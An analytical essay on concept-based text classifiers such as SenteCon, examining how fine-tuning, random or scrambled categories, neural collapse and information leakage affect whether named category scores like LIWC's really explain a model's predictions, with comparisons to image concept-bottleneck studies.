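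In the same paper, when BERT read two sentences joined by "and" that used one word in different senses, the share of words closer to the wrong sense rose to 8.23%. An encoder can mix meanings across unrelated sentences, which is a concern for scoring whole reviews or interviews. Lin and Morency tested single words within sentences, not the whole-text averages that SenteCon normally uses.

Passing the five-word test is weak evidence that a score named "insight" measures insight, because a layer of 52 arbitrary directions might pass it too. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* reports that BERT's embeddings identified the sense of a word with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always choosing the most common sense. Accuracy was still 68.0% after a random matrix reduced the embeddings to 64 numbers, though it was only 64.6% with 32. So 64 numbers that don't stand for anything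 can still preserve some distinctions between senses.

Lin and Morency report only one set of results for this test. Comparing the two encoders might have helped to explain the effect of fine-tuning. For instance, if the fine-tuned encoder still separated the two meanings of "bright", that would suggest that the drop in agreement has some cause other than a loss of context.

### An unexplained drop and a proposed remedy

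Lin and Morency list the drop in agreement among SenteCon's limitations and write that the reason for it is not immediately obvious. One candidate is that fine-tuning moves the embeddings with no regard for the categories. Their suggested remedy, a second training objective that rewards agreement with people, would change the loss, which is the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes. One way to write it is

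total loss = prediction loss + λ × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the correlation with readers' ratings and λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. With λ at zero this is ordinary fine-tuning. Raising λ would show how much accuracy, if any, has to be given up for a given level of agreement.

The obstacle is getting enough ratings. Covering MELD's 9,989 training lines as thoroughly as the study's 100 lines would take about 3.1 million ratings. Developers could rate only a sample, or use the pre-trained encoder's scores instead of readers' ratings, although that would preserve the encoder's mistakes.

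Training the scores to agree with readers would also change what that agreement shows. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems that learn to explain their own predictions by imitating human-written explanations. These explanations tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. A concept layer has an advantage over these systems because its predictions do pass through its scores. Still, an "anger" score trained to match readers' ratings could follow them closely and carry cues to the outcome in its small deviations from them.

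### Word lists from less accurate models

Accuracy and readers' judgements also diverged in an earlier study with a different design. In *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on labelled text, extracted a list of the words that mattered most to each one, and asked crowd workers whether the words made sense. The classifiers predicted either the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews or one of five emotions in short texts.

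Two of the classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, did not use context. Their input was the average of a text's word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Geng and colleagues scored each word by feeding its vector alone into the classifier and recording the output. The other three classifiers used context. One was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order, and its attention weights served as the word scores. For the other two, fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa, they scored each word by masking it and recording how the output changed, and separately with SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the words of the text.

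Crowd workers judged the 100 highest-scoring words on each list and, for sentiment, also the 100 lowest-scoring words. Five workers labeled each word as "describes", "related" or "unrelated" to the emotion or sentiment. A word counted as reasonable if at least 80% of the responses were "describes" or "related". Agreement between workers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 to 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

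The table shows the percentage of reasonable words. Rare words appeared once in the training texts and common words at least five times. The F1 column gives each classifier's score, from 0 to 100, on new texts from the datasets it was trained on.

| Source of the word list | Classifier's F1 | Sentiment, rare | Sentiment, common | Emotion, rare | Emotion, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of word counts with labels | none | 7.0 | 32.9 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
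| Linear classifier | 79.1 | 31.2 | 59.5 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Small neural network | 78.7 | 37.2 | 63.7 | 16.6 | 22.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 89.9 | 11.5 | 59.7 | 11.4 | 21.0 |
| DistilBERT, masking | 82.5 | 17.5 | 56.2 | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 82.5 | 11.2 | 35.4 | 7.8 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa, masking | 85.1 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa, SHAP | 85.1 | 15.2 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the simpler, less accurate models produce lists that people find more interpretable. The results for rare sentiment words strongly support this. On Yelp, the small neural network's most positive words include "terrific" and "superb". DistilBERT's most positive words, found by masking, include "overcharging" and "gimmick", and its most negative include "tastiest".

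The rest of the table supports the conclusion less well. On common sentiment words, the LSTM's list was rated as highly as the linear classifier's, although the LSTM was the most accurate model on these datasets. On common emotion words, every list taken from a classifier scored between 18% and 23%. The extraction method also made a large difference, since switching from masking to SHAP reduced DistilBERT's share of reasonable common sentiment words from 56.2% to 35.4%. The simplest method, correlating word counts with labels, produced the worst list in every column, so simplicity alone does not make a list readable.

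The study also can't separate the effect of context from the effect of fine-tuning. The two simple classifiers used fixed word vectors, while DistilBERT and RoBERTa were both fine-tuned, and no list came from a transformer without fine-tuning. The study is consistent with the SenteCon result but isn't a second test of it.

The workers also judged the words, not the models. Geng and colleagues distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of the world, and they sought the second kind. They suggest that in "The food was pretty and tasty!", attention weights might highlight "and", SHAP might highlight "food" and the exclamation mark, and a hand-made list of positive words would highlight "pretty" and "tasty". Workers would rightly reject "and" as a positive word, but it could still have influenced the model's prediction.

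Readers' ratings of SenteCon likewise can show that "anger" fairly describes a line, but not that the prediction depends on the anger score. Testing this requires changing the scores and checking whether the predictions get worse, as Yeh and colleagues did with LIWC in substitution tests on depression data.

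## Why a fine-tuned concept layer can match the black box whatever its categories mean

Fine-tuned SenteCon+ was practically as accurate as fine-tuned MPNet, probably because fine-tuning had already arranged the embeddings by label. Linear algebra shows why almost any set of categories could then work about as well.

### A head on category scores is a head on the embedding

Let *u* be a text's embedding divided by its length, and let *v*₁ to *v*ₖ be the *k* category centroids, each divided by its length. The cosine similarity between the text and a category is then just the dot product of *u* and that category's *v*. A linear head with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ and constant *b* predicts

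*ŷ* = *w*₁(*v*₁ · *u*) + … + *w*ₖ(*v*ₖ · *u*) + *b* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) · *u* + *b*

The expression in the last pair of brackets is a single vector, with 768 entries for MPNet. A linear head on SenteCon's scores is therefore a linear head on the normalised embedding, except that its weight vector must lie in the span of the centroids (that is, it must be a weighted sum of them). The 52 LIWC centroids span at most 52 of the 768 dimensions, and Empath's 194 centroids span at most 194.

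The concept layer discards only the embedding's length and the part orthogonal to every centroid. If the best weight vector for the normalised embedding lies in the span of the centroids, the layer loses no accuracy.

The formula doesn't use the category names. Replacing the centroids for anger and work with their sum and their difference, neither of which has an obvious name, would change neither the span nor the set of predictions a linear head can make, though a penalty on large weights could change which of them training chooses. For prediction, the word lists matter only because they determine the span. The argument applies to SenteCon only with one centroid per category, because with several it takes the largest similarity, which is not a linear operation.

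### The theorem on random concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much a linear head can lose when the concepts have no meaning at all. Their experiments use images, but their theorem applies to any representation *z* with *d* numbers. They give each concept a random direction, drawing its *d* entries from a standard normal distribution. A linear head on the *k* resulting scores then tries to reproduce the output of a given head on the full representation, *f*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*. On average over the random draws, the squared error *E*(*k*) of the best such head satisfies

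*E*(*k*) ≤ λ (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² when *k* is less than *d*

*E*(*k*) = 0 when *k* is at least *d*

Here λ is the representation's largest variance along any direction, and ‖*w*‖² is the squared length of the original head's weight vector. The theorem assumes that the representation varies at least slightly in every direction.

The proof splits *w* into a part inside the span of the random concepts, which the new head can copy, and a part outside, which it can't. The span is equally likely to have any orientation, so on average it contains a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*, leaving 1 − *k*/*d* outside. Losing the outside part changes the output by an amount whose variance is at most λ times that part's squared length. With *d* random concepts, the span is the whole space with probability 1, so a linear head on them can exactly reproduce any linear head on the representation.

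SenteCon has far fewer categories than MPNet has dimensions. The factor 1 − *k*/*d* is 1 − 52/768, or about 0.93, for LIWC and 1 − 194/768, or about 0.75, for Empath. A model with no concepts can only predict a constant, and its squared error is at most λ‖*w*‖². LIWC's 52 categories lower that bound by 7%, and Empath's 194 by 25%. With a 4,096-dimensional encoder, the factors would be 0.99 and 0.95.

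The theorem alone therefore guarantees very little for SenteCon. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, since lexicon centroids are averages of the embeddings of real words rather than random vectors, and so may point in directions in which texts differ. But overlapping categories such as sadness and negative emotion probably have similar centroids, so the second would add little to the span.

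### What happens when embeddings vary in only a few directions

MPNet embeddings have 768 dimensions, but the number of concepts needed depends on how many directions the embeddings actually vary in. If they vary in only *r* directions, the same proof works with *r* in place of *d*, and *r* random concepts are enough for zero error. Named categories are also enough if their centroids differ along all *r* directions.

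Training on class labels pushes embeddings towards this state, because a classifier needs few directions to separate the classes. The averages of *K* classes span at most *K* − 1 directions around their common centre. That is at most two directions for MELD's three sentiments and six for its seven emotions, far fewer than SenteCon's 52 categories.

A two-dimensional example shows how the names become irrelevant. Suppose fine-tuning on reviews has placed a favourable review at (1, 0.05) and an unfavourable one at (−1, 0.05), and that three categories have the following centroids:

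| Category | Centroid | Score of favourable review | Score of unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Work | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.87 | 0.92 |
| Leisure | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.96 | −0.93 |

Each category separates the two reviews on its own. Neither review mentions work, but the work centroid leans slightly towards the unfavourable side, at −0.2. Cosine similarity ignores the centroid's length, so this small lean still produces a large difference between the reviews' work scores. A category would be useless only if its centroid were almost at right angles to the line between the classes. A centroid at (0, 0.1), for instance, would give both reviews a score of 0.05.

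Real embeddings also vary within each class. As a rough model, suppose the averages of two equally common classes lie a distance *a* on either side of their midpoint, and that texts in each class vary around their average by the same amount *s* in all 768 directions, following a normal distribution. The accuracy of the best linear head on the full embedding then depends only on the ratio *a*/*s*. A set of *k* random concepts reduces that ratio by a factor of about √(*k*/768), which is 0.26 for 52 concepts and 0.50 for 194. The expected accuracies are:

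| *a*/*s* | Full embedding | 194 random concepts | 52 random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 77% | 65% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Random concepts can lose most of the separation between classes that are far apart and still classify nearly every text correctly, but they lose much of the accuracy when the classes overlap.

Fine-tuned MPNet misclassified 6.6% of the test sentences in SST. This fits the model if the encoder placed most of these sentences firmly in the wrong group, since a concept layer would then repeat the errors. In that case, the layer and the black box should disagree on very few texts, which researchers could check by comparing their predictions one by one.

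The same model does not explain the results with a pre-trained encoder. On SST, plain SenteCon with LIWC lost only 3 points, much less than we would expect from the top row of the table. Either LIWC's centroids point in more useful directions than random ones, or real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. The choice of categories may therefore matter more when the encoder is pre-trained.

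### How far fine-tuned encoders go in this direction

The extreme case is called neural collapse. According to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), examples of the same class become more alike inside a network as training continues, while the class averages approach equal lengths, with equal angles between them. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), links this to networks expressive enough to reach zero error on their training examples. A fully collapsed network in effect assigns each text to the class with the nearest average.

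Researchers track the collapse with a ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them:

NC1 = (1/*K*) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their own class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around their common centre. The plus sign means a pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. NC1 approaches zero as the classes collapse.

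Ordinary fine-tuning may not reach neural collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to recognize toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of passes through the data. They also cite earlier work that found collapse only on the training examples, so the embeddings of new texts would remain more spread out.

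A partial version would be enough for the argument, and there is better evidence for it. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on five two-class tasks. They then kept only the highest-variance coordinate of each embedding and classified texts by whether it was above or below a threshold. The table gives the percent accuracy on SST-2 for five of the models.

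| Model | Full embedding | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| BERT | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.4 | 63.9 |
| DistilBERT | 90.1 | 54.4 |

Any linear head for two classes relies on a single direction, but that direction is usually a mixture of hundreds of coordinates. In GPT-2, one coordinate carried nearly all the information the head needed. BERT and RoBERTa, which are closer to MPNet in design, lost an average of 16% and 19% of their accuracy over the five tasks when using only their highest-variance coordinate. That coordinate isn't always the most informative. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's fifth most variable coordinate came within 0.56% of the full model's accuracy. Rudman and colleagues found it by testing every coordinate, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

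*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) broadly supports the same conclusion with a different measure, the number of clusters needed to group examples by label. Fine-tuning reduced this number, which means the labels were arranged more simply in the embedding space.

Another useful measure is effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of embeddings really uses. The usual formula is

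effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total spread that falls along direction *i* (the singular values of the embedding matrix, scaled to add up to 1). If 768 directions had equal shares, the effective rank would be 768. If one had 90% and the rest divided the remaining 10% equally, it would be 2.7. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets a fall in effective rank as a sign that the model now represents the task in a smaller subspace.

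Fine-tuning does not always reduce the rank steadily. In *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024), the rank of BERT's embeddings rose to a peak and then declined. That study used contrastive training, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart. SenteCon's encoders learned from class labels or ratings, and this kind of training favors discarding other information more than contrastive training does.

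Lin and Morency report no measure of rank or collapse, so this explanation of their near-tie is plausible but unconfirmed. Their MELD emotion results suggest that any collapse was incomplete on that task, since plain SenteCon with Empath still scored 3.5 points below the fine-tuned black box. If the embeddings had varied in only six directions, Empath's 194 categories should have been enough to match the black box. Computing the effective rank of the embeddings and the correlations among the category scores, before and after fine-tuning, would test this explanation directly.

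### Why the weights are not unique

Lin and Morency argue that a linear head on their categories makes the relationship between concepts and outcome clear without reducing accuracy. But if the scores rise and fall together, very different weights can produce the same predictions. In the two-dimensional example, three centroids share two dimensions, so each score is a combination of the other two. For every possible text,

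leisure = −2.05 × anger + 1.21 × work

with the coefficients rounded. Here are three heads that classify both reviews correctly, treating a positive output as favourable:

| Weight on anger | Weight on work | Weight on leisure | Output for favourable review | Output for unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| −2.05 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.92 |

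The heads in the top two rows give identical outputs for every text, so no data could show which is right. Someone reading the weights would conclude from the top row that work is irrelevant, from the middle row that it makes a review more favourable, and from the bottom row that it makes one less favourable.

In a real layer, 52 centroids in 768 dimensions are unlikely to be exact combinations of one another, so there may be a single best set of weights. But if the embeddings vary mainly in *r* directions, there are 52 − *r* independent ways to change the weights with almost no effect on the predictions. There are 51 such ways for two fully separated classes (*r* = 1) and 46 for seven emotions (*r* = 6).

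Penalizing large weights selects one set of weights from the many, but the choice depends on the penalty. A penalty on squared weights tends to spread the weight over correlated categories, whereas a penalty on absolute weights tends to keep a few and set the rest to zero. Refitting the head on different samples of the data would reveal which weights are unstable. But a stable weight could still be misleading. If work were the only category in the example, its weight would be negative in every refit, even though no review mentions work.

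### A formal definition of information leakage

The work score in the example contains information about the outcome that the topic of work doesn't supply. Information theory can measure this extra information. The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about an outcome *Y*, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is how much knowing *A* reduces the uncertainty about *B*.

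Let *C* be the true value of a concept and *Ĉ* the model's score for it. Leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the outcome than the concept itself does:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into a measure between 0 and 1, the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL = max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) − *I*(*C*; *Y*)] / *H*(*Y*))

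Suppose all the reviews in the example resemble one of the two shown, both kinds are equally common, and none mentions work. The true value of work is then the same for every review, so it carries no information about the class. But the work score identifies the class perfectly, so it carries 1 bit of information about it, and its leakage is 1, the maximum.

A score can also carry extra information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues call this interconcept leakage and measure it by comparing the mutual information between two scores with that between the two true concepts. In the example, the leisure score can be predicted almost exactly from the work score, regardless of how work and leisure are related in real reviews.

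Comparing totals can miss some leakage. If a concept and its score each carry 0.3 bits about the outcome, the CTL is zero, even if that information doesn't overlap. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*), the information the score adds about the outcome once the true concept is known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well the two classifiers predict the outcome.

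*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a score must contain no information about the input beyond its concept, whether or not that information helps predict the outcome. By this standard, nearly every cosine score computed from a text embedding leaks, with or without fine-tuning.

All these definitions need true concept values, which a lexicon-based layer doesn't have. LIWC counts would be a poor substitute because they miss context, so a score that correctly recognized sadness in a sentence without sad words would appear to leak. Readers' ratings are better, but those for SenteCon cover only 100 lines and use a three-point scale. A score could therefore predict the outcome better than the ratings by measuring anger more finely. No one appears to have published a leakage measurement for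 SenteCon.

### Is leakage always a defect?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a concept-based model unsafe to supervise. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts don't cover. The model may therefore encode signs of spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

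Their experiments show that ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. On a dataset of computer-generated shapes, they trained two models that both predicted the concepts and the outcome with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones. One model performed as well as a head trained on the true concepts, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower. The weaker model had been trained with a tenth as much weight on concept accuracy.

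The causes of leakage they identify include too little concept supervision, concept representations that can hold too much information, and an incomplete list of concepts. Fine-tuned SenteCon is exposed to all three because its encoder receives no concept supervision, its scores are continuous, and general-purpose word lists were not designed to cover everything that matters for a given task.

Almudévar and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for encoding anything else. They add a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept alone. In its simplest form, the penalty moves the score towards a fixed target for each value of the concept. Applying it to SenteCon would require concept labels for the training texts.

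*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is often the wrong goal, because concept lists are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. Its main example is identifying 200 bird species from photographs with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second model, whose linear head received 500 unnamed inputs as well as the 22 concepts, identified 73.3%.

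Both models predicted the concepts almost equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such leakage can be benign, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one.

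Comparing only the top weights can miss a large combined effect from many small weights on the 500 unnamed inputs. That effect must be large here, since the extra inputs raise accuracy by 26 points. The named concepts explain only part of the prediction, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges.

The paper proposes two conditions for benign leakage. The unnamed part must contain the information about the outcome that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must be in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, the training objective includes the model's error when every concept is set to its true value.

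Those conditions turned out to be too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when the concept condition holds exactly and the other holds almost exactly. The head may have learned to combine a particular mistake in the concept with the unnamed information. Correcting only the mistake then gives the head a combination it handles badly.

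They also tested models on bird photographs, correcting 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training objective from the earlier paper, correcting every concept reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point along the way. A new penalty on harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was usually small, and the penalty cut its average peak by 93%, but a user who corrects only a few concepts still can't be sure of improving the prediction.

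The argument that leakage can be benign doesn't apply well to fine-tuned SenteCon. The bird model keeps its extra information in separate, unnamed inputs, so correcting a named concept doesn't remove that information. In SenteCon, the extra information is inside the named scores. If a user saw that the favourable review doesn't mention work and changed its work score from −0.87 to 0, a head that relied on that score would lose its evidence that the review was favourable. A layer that kept the pre-trained category scores and added a few unnamed inputs from a fine-tuned encoder would be closer to the benign design, and would also show how much of each prediction the categories don't explain.

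### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose a practical control on leakage. Since even random concepts can reproduce the black box when there are enough of them, they limit how many the head may use. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

An ordinary SenteCon head gives every category a nonzero weight, so its NEC is 52 with LIWC or 194 with Empath. To lower NEC to a target such as 5, Srivastava and colleagues train the head with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, then remove the smallest remaining ones. They recommend comparing concept-based models at the same NEC, because more concepts allow more leakage.

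A low NEC also makes explanations more complete. Explanations often show only a model's top five concepts, which may account for little of the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights per class from three earlier bird classifiers, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. In their own model, trained to an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed. An explanation that lists only the top few categories of an ordinary SenteCon head is likely to be similarly incomplete.

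Limiting the number of concepts works less well when the encoder has already learned the task. In the two-dimensional example, a head that uses only the work score has an NEC of 1 and still classifies both reviews correctly. In the bird results, with five concepts per class, random concepts gave 25.4% accuracy on a general-purpose image encoder but 68.9% on one already trained to recognize the species, although the two encoders also differ in design. With a fine-tuned encoder, a low NEC limits how many scores a reader has to examine, but it doesn't show that those scores measure the concepts they are named after.

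## Experiments that replace the categories with scrambled or random ones

A substitution experiment tests whether a model's predictions depend on what its categories mean. Researchers replace the categories with meaningless ones, keep the texts, the outcome and the final model the same, and measure accuracy again. Accuracy should fall if the predictions depend on that meaning, so if it stays the same, the model can predict equally well without it.

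The result depends on what information the substitution removes. Giving each person someone else's LIWC scores removes all information about that person, so it tests whether the scores are informative. Filling a category with random words removes its meaning, but an encoder's score on that category still varies with the text, so this tests whether it matters which words the category groups together.

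### Substitutes for LIWC in depression data

Yeh and colleagues replaced people's LIWC scores in five collections of recorded speech and transcripts:

| Corpus | Language and setting | People | Labelled depressed | Median transcript length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 189 | 56 | 1,293 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 275 | 66 | 849 |
| EATD | Chinese, speaking tasks | 162 | 30 | 68 |
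| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | 52 | 23 | 641 |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 99 | 85 | 1,855 |

Yeh and colleagues represented each person by features from pre-trained encoders, which they did not fine-tune, added that person's LIWC percentages, and trained linear classifiers to predict the depression label. One main setting combined features from the speech encoder XLSR-53 with MPNet embeddings of the transcripts and 91 numbers computed from the speech features. The other used WhiSPA, a speech encoder trained to reflect the meaning and psychological content of what people say.

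The experiment compared the real LIWC scores with no LIWC scores and with three substitutes. The rotated version replaced the named categories with mixtures of them that keep nearly all the information. The shuffled version gave each person another person's complete set of scores. The random version separately drew a value for each category from those seen in the training data, so it also broke the relationships between categories.

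The table shows macro-F1 with real LIWC scores minus macro-F1 with each alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Alternative | Speech and text | WhiSPA |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.008) | −0.008 (−0.021 to 0.010) |
| Rotated | +0.009 (−0.001 to 0.019) | +0.024 (0.003 to 0.056) |
| Shuffled | +0.008 (0.005 to 0.011) | −0.001 (−0.019 to 0.021) |
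| Random | +0.006 (0.003 to 0.010) | −0.003 (−0.021 to 0.022) |

None of these eight planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Adding LIWC made almost no difference in either setting, or in a supplementary setting without the 91 extra numbers, where macro-F1 rose by 0.003.

The advantage over rotated scores is not evidence that the category names matter. In theory, a linear classifier with the usual penalty on squared weights makes the same predictions after a pure rotation, so the difference probably comes from another processing detail. Most of the average advantage in the WhiSPA setting also comes from one corpus, DAIC-WOZ, where the difference was 0.084. Yeh and colleagues likewise caution against treating this comparison as a test of what the categories mean.

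### Why five corpora could not settle the question

The significance test that Yeh and colleagues used could not have found a significant difference. They averaged the results within each corpus, which left five differences per comparison. The test calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of those differences would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns. Even if all five point the same way, the all-positive and all-negative patterns are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and correcting for eight comparisons can only raise it.

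If nine corpora all agreed in direction, the p-value would reach its smallest possible value of 2/512, or about 0.004, which is low enough for a single comparison out of eight to remain significant after the correction at the usual 5% level.

The directions of the differences are therefore more informative than the verdict. In the speech-and-text setting, real LIWC scores beat shuffled ones in all five corpora, by 0.003 to 0.013. Yeh and colleagues consider this compatible with a weak signal in people's word use. With WhiSPA, adding LIWC raised macro-F1 in E-DAIC but lowered it in the other four corpora.

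To check that the procedure could detect a larger effect, they applied it to the transcript embeddings, adding these to XLSR-53 alone. Real embeddings beat shuffled ones by 0.082 and random ones by 0.057. These differences weren't significant after correction either, since the test again had only five corpora.

The comparison between embeddings and LIWC is uneven. The embeddings were tested as the only text features, whereas LIWC in the speech-and-text setting was tested alongside embeddings of the same transcripts. The gap of 0.082 between real and shuffled embeddings also overstates how much the embeddings help, because macro-F1 was only 0.046 higher with them than without them. The other 0.036 comes from shuffled embeddings making the classifier worse than having none. With 768 irrelevant inputs and at most 275 people, a classifier can easily learn chance patterns.

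LIWC scores still differed between the groups. Yeh and colleagues measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. In the two English corpora, people labelled depressed used more anxiety words (*d* = 0.64 and 0.60) and more first-person singular pronouns (*d* = 0.36 and 0.32). In the Chinese corpora, the pronoun difference was close to zero or slightly negative. The results are hard to compare across languages because the LIWC dictionaries recognized about 96% of the words in the English transcripts but only 72% to 83% in the Chinese ones.

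A category can differ between groups and still add little to a prediction if other features already contain the same information. That explanation has not been shown to apply here. When Yeh and colleagues tried to predict the LIWC scores from the other features, the average R² was negative in every corpus and setting, though the samples were small and they did not tune the regression.

The study is weak evidence about SenteCon. It adds LIWC to other features, so the classifier can predict from those features alone, whereas SenteCon's linear head has only the categories as input. The study also uses ordinary word counts, which can be inaccurate but can't contain hidden cues to the outcome from an encoder. Testing for those cues requires replacing the concepts in a layer that an encoder computes, and the closest published experiments use images.

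### Random concepts in image models

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tested concept layers built much like SenteCon's. They used CLIP, a pair of pre-trained encoders that place images and phrases in the same 512-dimensional space, and kept the encoders fixed. Each concept score is the cosine similarity between an image and a phrase, and a linear head predicts the class from the scores.

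The random version uses phrases of one to five words drawn from a list of about 500,000 English words. The table compares these with phrases that a language model wrote for the task and with a linear head on the full embedding. Accuracies are percentages.

| Task | Classes | Phrases | Full embedding | Task phrases | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 10 | 60 | 94.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
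| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 100 | 200 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| UCF-101, human actions | 101 | 202 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 |
| CUB-200, bird species | 200 | 400 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 200 | 400 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

Replacing the phrases with random ones lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on the everyday-object tasks and TinyImageNet, but by 13 points on bird species. CLIP's general-purpose embeddings probably separate bird species less clearly, so phrases about beaks and plumage help more. On ImageNet, where the phrases outnumber the embedding's dimensions, using random phrases made no measurable difference to accuracy.

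Accuracy also rose with the number of concepts. On CIFAR-10, it was 63.5% with 8 random phrases, 84.0% with 32, 91.3% with 128 and 92.6% with 512. In theory, 512 random concepts lose nothing here, so the 2-point gap to the full embedding suggests that training doesn't always find the best solution.

Wang and Paschke reduce the influence of random concepts by replacing the single layer with a decision tree, in which each of the four branching points uses only a share of the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the tree matched the ordinary layer with task phrases, scoring 91.6%, but scored only 76.5% with random ones. Its accuracy therefore depended much more on the choice of phrases than the ordinary layer's did, because each decision used fewer concepts. When the tree received four times as many random phrases, its accuracy was again close to the ordinary layer's.

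*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used terms from Roman law and strings of random letters as concepts, which were even less relevant. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a linear concept layer remained more than 85% accurate with either list. The 2,500 random strings outnumbered the 2,048 numbers in the image encoder's output, which made it easier for meaningless concepts to preserve accuracy. This would be much harder with SenteCon's 52 LIWC categories.

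Adding a non-linear step between the embedding and the concept scores made the choice of concepts matter. Random concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Part of this drop may occur because it is hard to train the layer to reproduce meaningless scores, since the layer's accuracy also varied more from run to run. Tapli and colleagues recommend that all studies of concept layers compare a relevant list with an irrelevant one.

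### What the image results suggest about text

The same arithmetic applies to text, because a linear head on cosine similarities works the same way with any encoder. LIWC's 52 categories equal 7% of MPNet's 768 dimensions, about the same share as 32 phrases in CLIP. Empath's 194 categories equal 25%, the same share as 128 phrases. Text tasks with two to seven classes may need even fewer directions than CIFAR-10, which has ten.

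With a pre-trained encoder, random categories would probably reduce accuracy more on MELD emotion than on film reviews. The embedding already separates favourable from unfavourable reviews fairly well, as CLIP does with everyday objects, but emotions in short lines of dialogue are harder to separate, as bird species are for CLIP. Fine-tuning the encoder should shrink the loss in accuracy on both tasks. These predictions are uncertain because the encoders and tasks differ in many other ways.

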